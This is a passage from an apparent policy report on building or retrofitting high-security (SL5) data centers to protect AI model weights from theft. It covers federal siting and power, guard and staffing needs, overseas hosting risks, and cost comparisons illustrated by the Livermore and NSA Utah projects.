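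The Defense or Energy Department would then build small pilot facilities that run models but do not do pretraining, the long first stage of training. The pilots would test individual components, train staff and handle sensitive government work. In an emergency, they would also house models that turned out to be critical only after training. RAND may mean something similar when it recommends SIDCs for "emergency response", since a slow, intermittent service would be poorly suited to most other emergencies.

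If the pilots succeeded, the government would build full-scale facilities costing tens of billions of dollars. It would own them and run them through partnerships with companies, as the Energy Department does with its national laboratories. Nevo also wants the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA to attack important AI systems in quarterly exercises, using undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and manipulation of staff. Some tests would use insiders' credentials to check the defenses against rogue employees. These exercises would test RAND's claim much better than reviewing drawings would.

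Nevo argues that companies won't spend enough on their own, because they bear only part of the harm from a theft and fear falling behind their rivals. This is a good reason for public funding, though not necessarily for public ownership, since a government could also subsidize a company-owned facility. Companies may hesitate to put their most valuable models in a government facility. Nevo doesn't specify the computing capacity or break down the tens of billions, so the figure can't serve as a budget.

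### What governments and companies have begun

Official interest in the problem grew in 2025. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* described a study that had circulated inside the White House. In July, the US government's AI Action Plan called for "new technical standards for high-security AI data centers" (ANSI, 2025) and for military and intelligence facilities that could resist the most capable states (GovCIO, *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*). The NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson, which is part of the response, is voluntary, but Wiley's lawyers note that earlier NIST publications have become requirements in federal contracts.

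On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) promises a buildout of high-security computing facilities "to run future AI systems at scale". Mondaq reports that officials had 90 days to write a roadmap that includes commissioning such facilities, and 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies on vetting staff, testing defenses and securing data centers. Both deadlines have passed, but agencies may never publish the roadmap. The memorandum also calls for a test range for national security AI, which, according to War on the Rocks, depends on funding from Congress.

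The Pentagon's "AI Arsenal" budget request for fiscal year 2027 is $29.5 billion, according to *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026). This is on the scale that Nevo suggested, but only part of it would go to "highly secure" government-owned data centers, because the request also covers supercomputers, chips and an investment fund. Congress may not approve the request, and the data centers would not necessarily meet SL5.

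Private companies are moving faster, with less specialized designs. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, and the defense contractor Leidos will run CoreWeave's cloud inside SCIF-accredited data centers. Accreditation covers the protection of classified information in the building. It does not show that the cloud software omits the functions Comer and Young would remove, so the project looks closer to a general-purpose system with added controls.

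The Army has also chosen developers for two large data centers on its land, at Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Truthout's *Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers* reports that private investors will pay for them under 50-year leases. The Army will receive computing capacity instead of rent, and the developers may sell the remaining capacity commercially. The Fort Bliss site covers 1,384 acres. If it were square, a hall at its center would be nearly 1.2 kilometers from the boundary, and in open air the hall's signals would be about 40 dB weaker at the boundary than at 10 meters. An Army spokesperson confirmed that these are commercial data centers, so their main security advantages may be the land, the fence and the guards.

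Commercial financing also makes it harder to control what goes into a building. A House committee's version of the 2027 defense bill would ban Chinese-built components in data centers on military bases. *Trump's Push to Build Data Centers for the US Military* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that the Army called this an "unworkable standard" that would drive away more than $1.3 billion in private capital. Banning parts by country of origin is a crude safeguard, since a spy can tamper with American parts too, but IAPS also recommends discouraging Chinese components. An SL5 designer would need much stricter control over parts than the ban provides, which investors who object to the ban are unlikely to accept.

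The Army has since offered land at nine bases to other developers. Wilkins (2026) reports in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* that the Army will not consider any proposal for a data center without its own power plant.

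## Placing new secure campuses near large power supplies

The Army's insistence on new power plants reflects a national electricity shortage. An average American home draws about 1.2 kilowatts, so a one-gigawatt campus uses as much electricity as about 830,000 homes. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, cites a reported load of about 30 megawatts for training GPT-4 and plans for a single supercomputer that would draw up to 5 gigawatts. Many American sites have room for a fenced hall with a wide empty margin around it, but few can get that much electricity soon.

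*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, estimates that a major US data center takes about 24 months from project approval to running chips. This rough median mostly reflects fast places such as Texas, where OpenAI energized the first 147 megawatts of its Stargate data center in Abilene in 13 months. In the paper's model, a year's delay hurts a project more than a doubling of the electricity price, so developers build wherever they can get power soonest.

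### From bare land to electricity

The 24 months exclude the time a company spends finding land and planning permits, which is mostly private and hard to measure. Federal land provides a public example. The Energy Department listed its Savannah River Site as a candidate in April 2025 and chose a developer to negotiate with 15 months later, in July 2026. The parties still had to agree on a lease.

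The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires an environmental review of any major project that uses federal land or money. Agencies can exempt types of work that do little environmental harm, which cuts the review from months or years to weeks, according to IFP. Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects* reports that the Energy Department told developers interested in its Idaho site it would use these exemptions liberally. States and counties have their own rules, and some counties have stopped approving data centers.

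Before connecting a new campus to the grid, the utility studies whether its lines and substations can carry the load, then upgrades them if they can't. TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025* reports waits of four to seven years for a connection in regions such as Virginia. If the site also needs a new transmission line, that takes 10 years on average and sometimes more than 20.

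High-voltage transformers, which step the grid's voltage down for the site, are often custom-built. *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, rebuilding.tech's shorter version of IFP's proposal, puts their lead time at one to two years, two to four times what it was five years earlier. A company can order transformers before it has its permits if it is willing to risk the money.

A campus can avoid waiting for the grid by generating power on site. An efficient gas plant can take as little as three years to build, but GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, has reportedly sold its output beyond 2030. Reactors take longer, and the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia opened seven years late. IFP is more hopeful about advanced geothermal power and calculates that 1,500 wells could supply 5 gigawatts, though nobody has run such a system at that scale.

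Most of these lead times date from about early 2025, and demand has grown since, so the waits are probably no shorter now. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (June 2026) still describes weak supply chains for electrical equipment as a threat to meeting AI demand by 2030.

A developer doesn't have to add all these waits together, because the crew can build the hall while the utility builds the connection. Roughly,

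time to opening = land + permits + the longer of (power, hall)

The table assumes an ordinary hall takes two years to build, in line with the 19 to 25 months implied by the modular-construction figures in an earlier section.

| Source of power | Wait for power | Time left over for security work |
|---|---|---|
| Congested grid, as in Virginia | 4 to 7 years | 2 to 5 years |
| New gas plant, turbines already reserved | About 3 years | About 1 year |
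| Grid with spare capacity, new transformers | 1 to 2 years | None |
| Campus that already has power | None | None |

On a congested grid, a builder could shield the hall, test it and have it accredited while waiting for power, without delaying the opening. Faster modular construction would not open the hall any sooner there. At a site with quick power, each month of shielding work delays the opening by a month. Developers prefer these sites, so competition for early power removes the wait during which they could have done the security work without delay.

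### Power that is already there

The main advantage of a retrofit is that the campus already has electricity, along with a substation, water and fiber, so nobody has to apply for them again.

The owner can keep an existing power connection without accepting an old hall's low ceilings and unrecorded pipes. Suppose a campus has a 100-megawatt connection and four full halls of 25 megawatts each. The owner builds a new shielded hall on spare land beside them and moves one old hall's work elsewhere on the day the new one opens. The campus never draws more than 100 megawatts, so the utility probably has little to upgrade. The new hall still has the same neighbors and is limited by the old plot's distance from the road.

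A connection of that size is enough to run or adapt finished models but too small for frontier training, since Abilene alone had more than 200 megawatts of computing by December 2025.

Old power stations offer larger grid connections. IFP counts 74 US coal plants that were due to close by the end of 2029, with a total capacity of 35 gigawatts, or an average of about 470 megawatts each. RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* estimates that a set of reforms to grid connection, including letting new generators use spare connection rights at existing sites, could free roughly 65 to 130 gigawatts. RAND's *Accelerating Large-Scale Grid Infrastructure Projects to Win the AI Race* calls the use of existing assets the most practical near-term strategy. Its best example is the Rockport power plant in Indiana, which it estimates could represent 4.2 gigawatts of dependable capacity by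 2030. A secure campus on such a site could combine a new building with an existing grid connection, which would give it most of the advantages of both upgrading and building new.

### RAND's ranking of sites

RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (March 2026) assessed 17 Energy Department sites, two private data centers and three retired power plants. It rated them in five categories: energy supply, the energy system, supporting infrastructure, environmental factors, and governance and community considerations. Most of the 22 sites were rated as moderate prospects. The top three were the Stargate data center and the Pantex site, both in Texas, and the Kansas City National Security Campus in Missouri.

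RAND's general finding is that reusing existing infrastructure is key, and that probably explains much of the result. Stargate was already running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia chips. Pantex and Kansas City are working sites of the US nuclear weapons program, with roads and utilities in place. Texas also approves and connects projects quickly.

Security was not one of the ranking's five categories. Two of the top three sites are guarded weapons sites, but they ranked high for their energy and infrastructure. A company can use the ranking to list candidate sites, but would have to assess their distance, neighbors and guards itself.

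A later study, RAND's *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands*, added 12 military sites that the Pentagon had offered for lease and estimated the cost of powering a one-gigawatt data center at 31 locations. Sites in the Southwest ranked best in most scenarios and several in the Northeast consistently ranked near the bottom, but no site led under all conditions. Nearly every federal site lacked enough existing generation, so even a well-ranked site would usually need a new power plant.

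RAND also ran an exercise with 14 people from government and industry in which local opposition, lawsuits and disputes over infrastructure at a federally approved site grew into overlapping legal, political and security crises. The operators of a secure campus will have the same neighbors for decades and need them to report strangers.

### Power in return for security

IFP would use the electricity shortage to get companies to improve security. Like Nevo, IFP thinks that competing companies underinvest in security. These companies want access to power more than anything else the government can offer. IFP therefore proposes that the US government set up "special compute zones", where companies could quickly build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts if they met strong security requirements.

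The government's side of the bargain is faster permits, loans for new kinds of power plant, and use of the Defense Production Act to move orders for turbines and transformers to the front of the queue. In return, the builders, operators and users of the clusters would have to protect their supply chains, staff, hardware and networks against the most sophisticated attackers. IFP lists existing standards they should meet:

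- the Pentagon's highest certification level for contractors who hold sensitive unclassified information
- the government's "high impact" baseline for cloud services
- the top level of a federal model for controlling access to data
- NIST standards for secure software, sensitive unclassified information and cryptographic hardware

IFP concedes that these standards are not enough against the strongest attackers, and none of them is a building code for shielded AI halls. It wants agencies to fill the gap. Intelligence officers would advise builders, the NSA and others would stage attacks to test the sites, and the FBI could help to screen staff. Agencies would also track and guard shipments. Nevo later proposed similar measures for government-owned facilities, but under IFP's plan the companies own the buildings. IFP's proposal dates from early 2025, before the SL5 draft, and a zone set up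 now could require the draft's Red Zones and shielded racks instead.

Some of the permitting ideas would also improve security. IFP suggests using the protections for classified information to keep environmental reviews of sensitive sites out of public view. That would help with a problem Britain's NPSA has raised, that design details appear on public planning portals. But IFP also presents the secrecy as a way to limit lawsuits by opponents, and people who can't see or challenge a plan may well become angry neighbors like those in RAND's exercise.

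Only companies that need the government's help have reason to accept this bargain. A developer that can open in Texas in 13 months has little reason to accept years of inspections in exchange for a permit. Earlier delivery of gas turbines would be a stronger incentive, if the government could move a buyer up a queue that runs past 2030.

### Federal land offers to late 2026

The government has since offered much of what IFP wanted. In July 2025 the Energy Department picked four of its 16 candidate sites for AI data centers with their own power. Hellbender Press' *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* (August 2026) reported that the department had stopped taking proposals for Oak Ridge, one of the four, and turned its attention to Kentucky and Ohio. Ohio's Portsmouth site was not among the four.

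| Site | Developer | Planned campus | Planned power | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SoftBank and SB Energy | 10 GW | 10 GW new, at least 9.2 GW of it gas | Lease announced March 2026 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield; NextEra for power | 1.8 GW | 2 GW gas, up to 2.6 GW of batteries | Completion expected in 2031 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 GW | 2 GW, gas first and nuclear later | Chosen for lease talks July 2026 |
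| Idaho National Laboratory | Choice due December 2025 | No minimum size | Developer arranges its own | Up to 100,000 acres on offer |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | None | None | Closed to proposals, August 2026 |

The Ohio figures come from a Department of Energy fact sheet (2026). The Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* describes the Ohio campus as a frontier training data center covered by a federal program for coordinating permits. The Kentucky figures come from the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) covers South Carolina.

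More sites may follow. On December 1, 2026, the Energy Department said it was drafting agreements with Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma for nuclear fuel cycle campuses. The campuses may also include power generation and data centers, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus* (2026). Idaho is still negotiating, and no state has a final agreement. Army land at Fort Bliss, Dugway and nine other bases adds to the possible sites.

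The published terms for these federal sites are mostly about money, with no public sign that developers must protect model weights. SB Energy has to pay for $4.2 billion of transmission work, help with cleanup and spend $40 million on local communities. At Portsmouth and Paducah, the developers have promised not to pass their power costs on to other customers. Neither Energy Department announcement includes a security condition, and Hogan Lovells lists none for Idaho, though the leases may contain security conditions that are not public. RAND recommends that the government write guidelines on who is responsible for security in these partnerships, which suggests that this is not yet settled.

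Brookfield will develop and operate the Paducah campus, so an AI laboratory there would probably be a tenant and need Brookfield's consent for shielding and guards. A laboratory that wants SL5 should settle those terms before construction starts, while Brookfield can still change the design.

### Guards, distance and staff

The Department of Energy cited the four sites' security posture as an advantage when it chose them, according to Converge Digest's *US Dept of Energy picks 4 federal sites for AI data centers*. The advantage is real at Savannah River, which still handles nuclear materials, so the area has guards and people with clearances. Paducah and Portsmouth are former uranium enrichment plants where the main federal work is now cleanup, so a developer should check how much of the old protection remains.

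A large site also helps by keeping outsiders farther from the hall. Savannah River covers 803 square kilometers. If it were a circle, a hall at the center would be 16 kilometers from the boundary, and in open air its signals would be about 64 dB weaker there than at 10 meters. But the site has a university laboratory, a Forest Service office and several large contractors, whose staff and visitors can come much closer than the boundary. The protection therefore depends on the distance to the nearest person the AI laboratory hasn't vetted.

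The same distance slows the guards. A patrol 16 kilometers away needs about 19 minutes at 50 kilometers an hour, nearly four times the response time the SL5 draft allows for open storage. Guards who protect plutonium may also have orders to stay with it. A data center on a nuclear site therefore needs its own guard post, with the existing force as reinforcements. An accident or alarm in the nuclear part of the site could also force staff to evacuate the hall.

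Remote private sites have fewer neighbors, and unfamiliar vehicles are easier to notice there. However, police take longer to arrive, and an attacker may need to cut only one or two fiber routes to disconnect the site. The Energy Department's offer in Idaho illustrates the difficulty of building in remote places, since it doesn't include fiber, water rights, or access to the department's internal electricity network.

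Staffing may be the hardest part. If, as in the earlier examples, one server in 2,000 fails every hour and a cleared pair spends an hour on each repair, a gigawatt of such computers, about 136,000 servers, would keep 68 pairs at work at any moment. Covering those posts day and night would take about 680 people, or 68 people at a tenth of that failure rate. The whole 1.8-gigawatt campus at Paducah is supposed to create 600 permanent jobs. If failures are near the higher rate, an SL5 campus in a rural county would have to attract far more vetted technicians than an ordinary operator plans for, or leave many broken servers in place.

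People who already hold clearances would be good candidates. However, the SL5 draft would require the laboratory to vet them again, and hiring them would take them away from nuclear work. Researchers are easier to accommodate because they can stay in a city and work from a Red Zone office connected to the campus through the draft's paired encryptors.

Construction is expected to bring about 8,000 workers to Paducah and more than 10,000 to Portsmouth. Nobody can watch that many people closely, so the secure hall needs its own fence and small vetted crew from the first day of digging, with the power plant and ordinary halls outside the fence.

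### The power plant as a target

A campus with its own power plant can keep running when a storm or an attack takes down the regional grid, but its guards must also protect the plant. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that disabling transformers, generators or cooling can take a large cluster offline, and all of this equipment usually stands outdoors.

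A gas plant depends on a pipeline, which a saboteur can damage many kilometers from the nearest guard. Batteries cover only short gaps. The Energy Department says Paducah's batteries can deliver up to 2.6 gigawatts but doesn't state how long they can sustain that output. If they last four hours at full output, they hold 10.4 gigawatt-hours and could run the 1.8-gigawatt campus for a little under six hours. That is easily long enough to save checkpoints and shut down properly, but not to cover the one to two years it takes to replace a destroyed transformer.

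Spare transformers are among the most useful things a secure campus can buy, if it stores them well away from the ones in use. The power plant and the grid connection should also feed the halls through separate switchyards, because a single fire in a shared switchyard can cut off both.

Under the commercial deals, these plants are also supposed to sell their surplus to the grid. SB Energy has promised that the Portsmouth project will cut its own use or supply backup power to the local grid in emergencies. These arrangements will give outsiders some say in when the campus runs and let the grid operator see much of its load, except for the swings that batteries smooth out. Requests to cut power can go to the plant's control room, where a person relays them to the hall by telephone so that the control room and the hall need no network link.

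### Building abroad for earlier power

Building abroad saves less time than promoters suggest. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that reaching first operation takes about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The Emirati estimate excludes delays from the war with Iran. They assume a short war would add six months, bringing the total to 28.

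On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three AWS data centers in the Middle East. The strikes caused structural damage and interrupted power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage. Iran's state media said the Revolutionary Guard chose the site in Bahrain because it supported US military and intelligence work. Iran's military has also threatened OpenAI's planned Stargate site in the Emirates. Fences and a five-minute guard response do not stop drones. Underground halls, jamming and air defenses can help, but Brookings warns that they may not reliably stop sustained swarms or attacks on the surrounding power supply.

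Theft is the larger worry for model weights. A foreign host government may have legal powers to demand data or changes to how a facility operates, and its intelligence service can reach the builders, the guards and the power company. IFP argues that US agencies are much better able to detect and respond to attacks at home, and the stricter SCIF rules for construction abroad reflect a similar judgement. Brookings adds that a host gains leverage once it has a cluster that would be slow and expensive to replace.

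Brookings asks which work can safely go to which country, and does not rule out foreign hosting altogether. Serving ordinary customers from a nearby foreign hall is reasonable if the company could tolerate losing the model. A laboratory's strongest unreleased model is a poor candidate for foreign hosting, and saving two months would hardly justify the risk.

The pressure to build abroad would grow if American projects slowed down. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay at home would widen the Emirates' lead from two months to 14 and put Finland, Canada and India ahead of the United States as well. Finland and Canada are far from the drone threat in the Gulf, so a company that had to leave would do better to look there first and keep its own guards and administrators on the site.

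## Cost and time of the three routes compared

Nobody seems to have published what it costs to bring a working data center to SL5, or to build one at that level. A rough comparison is still possible, because much of the cost comes from idle chips and late openings, and economists have estimated what those cost. A company that wants 100 megawatts of secure computing has four costs:

total cost = construction + security works + compute lost while a hall is shut + value lost through late opening

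Construction means the ordinary building with its power and cooling. Security works are the shielding, filters, vestibules, alarms and tests. The formula leaves out the servers because they cost about the same on every route. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite Bank of America research that puts IT equipment at about 80 percent of capital spending on a current data center, so construction and security works together cover roughly the remaining fifth.

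### What a lost month costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that opening a year late costs an illustrative 100-megawatt US data center more than $500 million over its life. The calculations below use their detailed result of about $550 million, or $46 million a month.

Most of this loss comes from receiving the center's income later. The estimate values the center at about $10 billion over its life and discounts future income at about 6 percent a year after inflation. A one-year delay reduces that value to $10 billion/1.06, or $9.43 billion, a loss of about $570 million. The owner still earns the income, and usually has not yet paid for the chips, since they tend to arrive at the end of construction.

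A month's shutdown costs about four times as much as a month's delay, because the chips are already installed and grow out of date while idle, and the lost income is never recovered. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the revenue of such a center at nearly $200 million a month when it starts running at full capacity. Electricity is less than 5 percent of revenue in their baseline, so switching off saves little, and the net loss is about $190 million a month. Pricing a nine-month shutdown at the delay rate would give $410 million instead of $1.7 billion.

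Shutting down a hall costs only about as much as a late opening if the company closes it when its chips are due for replacement and postpones delivery of the new ones. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that owners replace their chips every four years.

These figures are uncertain because they assume a rental price of about $10 an hour per chip and chips that are busy 70 percent of the time. A 5 percent rise in revenue would raise the center's value by about 8.5 percent. The calculation also discounts by whole years, so results for parts of a year are uneven. A three-month delay comes out at $178 million, or $59 million a month. The calculation seems to leave out the research head start that a laboratory gains by opening early, so a company racing a rival would probably value each month more highly.

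### Three routes at 100 megawatts

Suppose a company runs a 100-megawatt site with modern liquid-cooled racks. In a retrofit, it empties the hall, builds a shielded room and brings the racks back. On the modular route, it divides the site into ten 10-megawatt panel rooms, which a factory builds and tests while the servers run. With a new campus, it builds elsewhere and keeps the old site open for ordinary work.

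Every range in this table is an assumption except the monthly losses, which come from the Carnegie estimates above.

| | Retrofit | Modular rooms | New campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | $100–300 million | $100–300 million | $1,000–1,500 million |
| Security works | $150–450 million | $200–600 million | $100–400 million |
| Time shut | 6–12 months | 4–8 months | None |
| Late opening caused by security works | None | None | 0–12 months |
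| Loss per month | $190 million | $190 million | $46 million |
| Total | $1.4–3.0 billion | $1.1–2.4 billion | $1.1–2.5 billion |
| Total at the midpoints | $2.2 billion | $1.7 billion | $1.8 billion |

The construction figures assume $10 million to $15 million per megawatt for a new site, and 10% to 20% of that for altering an existing one. There seems to be no published estimate of the extra cost of building a data hall to SCIF standards. Figures for secure offices would be a poor guide, since most of the money in a data hall goes into power and cooling.

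The cost of the security works therefore has to be estimated from their parts. The 758 racks in the earlier 100-megawatt example need about 1,400 square meters of floor space. A metal shell for a room of that size, 6 meters high, has a surface of about 3,700 square meters and costs $11 million at a guessed $3,000 per square meter. About 1,400 power filters at $20,000 each add $28 million, and shielded cabinets at $150,000 each add $114 million. Doors, coolant passages, alarms, a guard post, encryptors and testing could bring the total to around $250 million, the midpoint of the range for a new campus.

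Almost half of that sum pays for the cabinets. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether the racks need the full NSA specification, and the answer would therefore change this company's cost by perhaps $100 million. The estimate is higher for old buildings because crews have to work around what is already there, and because ten rooms need more doors and pipe passages than one.

Converting the ten modular rooms one at a time loses as much computing as converting them all at once, the equivalent of six months of the whole site, because each room is off for six months either way. The work would take five years, but the company would keep 90 percent of its machines running and could correct the mistakes of the first room in the second. The table also leaves out the difficulty of training one large model across ten rooms.

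### What changes the ranking

The ranges overlap almost completely, so the midpoints don't settle the choice. Three circumstances matter much more.

| Circumstance | Retrofit | Modular rooms | New campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint assumptions | $2.2 billion | $1.7 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Halls close when the chips are due for replacement | $0.9 billion | $0.9 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Company would build another 100 megawatts anyway | $2.2 billion | $1.7 billion | $0.5 billion |
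| New campus opens three years late because of power | $2.2 billion | $1.7 billion | $3.1 billion |

A retrofit that leaves the chips idle throughout costs less than a new campus only if the hall reopens within about 6.7 months. If the work falls between two generations of chips, the hall can stay shut for almost 28 months before the new campus becomes cheaper. Idling older chips costs less because they bring in less income. Once their monthly income has fallen by about a quarter, a nine-month retrofit costs about the same as the new campus.

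A company that is expanding anyway would pay for another building with or without SL5, so a secure campus adds only the security works and the delay. Most frontier laboratories are expanding fast, so this is probably the most realistic row for them if they can find a site with power.

Power supply is the main weakness of the new campus. A three-year delay on a center worth $10 billion costs about $1.6 billion, which is more than the midpoint of the building's price range. A company facing a long wait for a grid connection would do better to work on a site it already has.

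None of these totals includes the risk of theft before the protection is in place. Suppose, for illustration, that a theft would cost the company $5 billion and the chance of one is 4 percent a year. Each year without protection then adds an expected loss of $200 million. A campus that opens 18 months after a retrofit would add $300 million, which is enough to change which route costs least when the totals are close.

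These figures roughly agree with Nevo's estimate that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. If construction is a fifth of capital spending, a 100-megawatt site with $1.25 billion of construction would cost about $6 billion including servers, and a gigawatt site about $60 billion. The security works would be around 4 percent of the total, so most of Nevo's estimate may be the cost of an ordinary campus of the same size.

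### A retrofit at Livermore

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which runs supercomputers for the US nuclear weapons program, completed one of the best-documented retrofits of a sensitive computing center. According to the lab, the $100 million project raised the center's power supply from 45 to 85 megawatts and its cooling capacity from 10,000 to 28,000 tons (about 35 to 98 megawatts of heat).

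The engineering firm Burns & McDonnell announced its contract to design the project in November 2018 (ExchangeMonitor, *Kansas City Company Gets Livermore Design Contract to Support Future Exascale Computers*, 2018). LLNL announced the start of construction in June 2020 (*Exascale Computing Facility Modernization*, 2020). The National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that runs the weapons program, approved the project's completion on May 5, 2022 (NNSA, 2022). Design and construction took about three and a half years, of which construction took about 23 months. The project finished nine months early and $9 million under budget, despite the pandemic. But planning and development had taken more than 15 years, so a company can't assume that a similar project would be quick from conception to completion.

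The extra 40 megawatts cost $2.5 million per megawatt. At that rate, adding 100 megawatts would cost $250 million, which is within the range assumed for altering an old site. Prices have risen since 2022, so the upper half of that range is the safer guess.

Burns & McDonnell described a design that altered about 50,000 square feet of data center floor, but crews put the heavy equipment, including a high-voltage line, transformers and cooling towers, beside the building. At the opening, the agency's administrator said the laboratory could now bring in a second supercomputer without first turning off El Capitan, which it was about to install. An AI company with spare power and cooling could avoid a shutdown in the same way when it replaces its chips.

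Livermore's project did not provide everything an AI campus would need. The official accounts describe power and cooling work but no new shielded room, and as a weapons laboratory, Livermore already had guards and cleared staff. The government also does not sell time on its computers, so the $100 million includes no lost revenue. The case therefore supports the construction line in the table but does not test the larger cost, which is the revenue lost during the months the hall is shut.

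A similar project at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, went equally well. The Next Platform reports that a cooling upgrade projected at around $100 million in 2018 finished ten months early and $20 million under budget. More than twenty years earlier, the building it serves cost $91 million. Without adjusting for inflation, the new cooling cost nearly as much as the whole building. Both projects earned public praise, so they may have gone better than the average government retrofit.

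### A new build in Utah

Miller (2009), in *NSA Plans $1.6 Billion Utah Data Center*, described two phases of 35 megawatts for the NSA's Utah Data Center, each costing $800 million, with the first due in March 2013. In its budget text, copied on Democratic Underground as *NSA Military Construction, Utah Datacenter FY 2010 Budget Estimates*, the agency instead requested 30 megawatts of computing first, with infrastructure sized for 65.

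NSA awarded a separate contract for utilities before the building contract, much as a company might order its substation before it has a final design. The US Army Corps of Engineers then awarded the $1.2 billion building contract, and Nextgov's *Army awards $1.2 billion contract for NSA data center in Utah* (2010) gives the site as 200 acres inside a 28,000-acre National Guard base. Construction of the million-square-foot center began on January 6, 2011, according to NSA's *Groundbreaking Ceremony Held for $1.2 Billion Utah Data Center* (2011). In a notice carried by SAM Daily (2012), the Corps said it expected the first of several facilities to be complete in October 2012.

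Then the electrical system failed repeatedly. The Wall Street Journal, citing project documents, reported ten meltdowns in 13 months, according to Fox News. These were arc faults, in which current jumps through the air between conductors and melts metal. They destroyed hundreds of thousands of dollars of equipment and delayed the opening by a year. The NSA confirmed electrical failures during testing, according to KSL's *NSA's Utah Data Center nearing final inspection*, and the Corps said any similar project could have them.

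The center missed its opening date of October 1, 2013, and Construction Dive also reported problems with the air handling. On October 28, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers told the contractors in *Life Safety Inverter Fire Alarm System Connections* (2013) that backup power units for life-safety equipment did not comply with the contract, and directed them to complete the installation.

The center was therefore at least seven months behind the 2009 plan, 33 months after construction began. The cost overrun is harder to establish because the $1.5 billion price given by KSL, a quarter more than the original contract, may cover more work than that contract did. AFCEA's undated notice *Director of National Intelligence Funding Utah Data Center Construction* reports a $479 million contract for the center. A budget table hosted by the Hawaii Department of Health (2022) lists $398 million for the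 project's second increment in fiscal 2011. These sums probably overlap, so adding them would overstate the total.

The Utah data center cost $1.2 billion in 2010 dollars. That is about $18 million per megawatt if the price covers the infrastructure for 65 megawatts, or $40 million per megawatt for the 30 megawatts of computing in the first request. The assumed cost of a new secure campus is $11 million to $19 million per megawatt, including construction and security works, so Utah is near the top of that range or well above it. At Utah's prices, a 100-megawatt campus with a six-month delay would cost $2.1 billion to $4.3 billion, and modular rooms would be the cheapest route under the midpoint assumptions.

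The comparison is imperfect because the NSA built the Utah center to store and process intelligence. It has a million square feet of floor, half of it for support facilities, while the racks of a 100-megawatt AI cluster need about 15,000 square feet. An AI campus spends less on floor and more on dense power and cooling, the systems that failed in Utah. The NSA also followed government contracting rules and had no customers waiting. If a 100-megawatt commercial center had opened a year late for the same reason, the delay would have cost about a thousand times as much as the ruined equipment, so it makes sense for a private builder to spend heavily on testing the power system early.

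### Whether security is cheaper at the outset

IAPS argues that including security features from the start is simpler and more cost-effective than retrofitting them, which is sometimes impossible. Its summary gives no cost figures, but the example can test part of the claim.

The security works cost $300 million in the retrofit and $250 million on the new campus, but that gap is an assumption, so it doesn't support IAPS's conclusion. The shutdown is better evidence because, at the midpoints, it accounts for $1.7 billion of the retrofit's $2.2 billion. IAPS would therefore be right even if the works cost the same at both sites. If the hall closes between two generations of chips, early work keeps a smaller advantage, with the retrofit costing $0.9 billion against $0.5 billion for adding security to a building that the company was going to build anyway.

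IAPS's claim is about designing security into a planned building. It does not imply that the owner of a working hall should abandon it and build another. In this example, doing so would add $1.25 billion and make the new campus more expensive than a retrofit that can wait for a chip replacement.

The completed projects do not directly support the claim. Two retrofits finished early and under budget, and the new build was late. But neither retrofit is known to have added a shielded room, so they are weak evidence about the kind of work IAPS had in mind.

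The claim also assumes that the company will need SL5 security. Many data centers will never hold a model that a state would spend a billion dollars to steal, so building all of them to SL5 would waste money.

### Ordinary campuses ready for a later upgrade

A company can also build an ordinary campus and leave room to add the security works later. The NSA did something similar in Utah, where it asked for 30 megawatts of computing but paid for infrastructure that could support 65. To add security later, the builder would have to reserve four things.

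| Reserve | During construction | Why it is hard to add later |
|---|---|---|
| Space | A clear strip around the racks for walls, vestibules and an inspection corridor; 5 to 6 meters of clear height; rooms for filters and guards | Racks, pipes and neighbors fill any space that has no owner |
| Separate utilities | A place for the hall's own transformer, valved branches on the water mains, positions for heat exchangers and a fire panel | New connections put the running halls at risk |
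| Slab strength | Capacity for racks of about 2.4 tonnes with their shields, plus the new walls and the frame of a steel ceiling | Crews can't strengthen a slab under running racks |
| Cable routes | Empty conduits from the hall to the edge of the site by two routes, and separate trays for secure cables | Trenches cross roads and live services |

The shield's metal floor may also be worth buying instead of reserving. The builder could install it before any racks arrive and leave its edges accessible for the future walls. A 1,400-square-meter steel floor 3 millimeters thick weighs about 33 tonnes and would cost perhaps a few million dollars. However, nobody could test the complete shield until the walls were up.

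The company would also have to watch the builders and keep the drawings private from the start, because reserved space does not help if someone has already planted a device under the floor.

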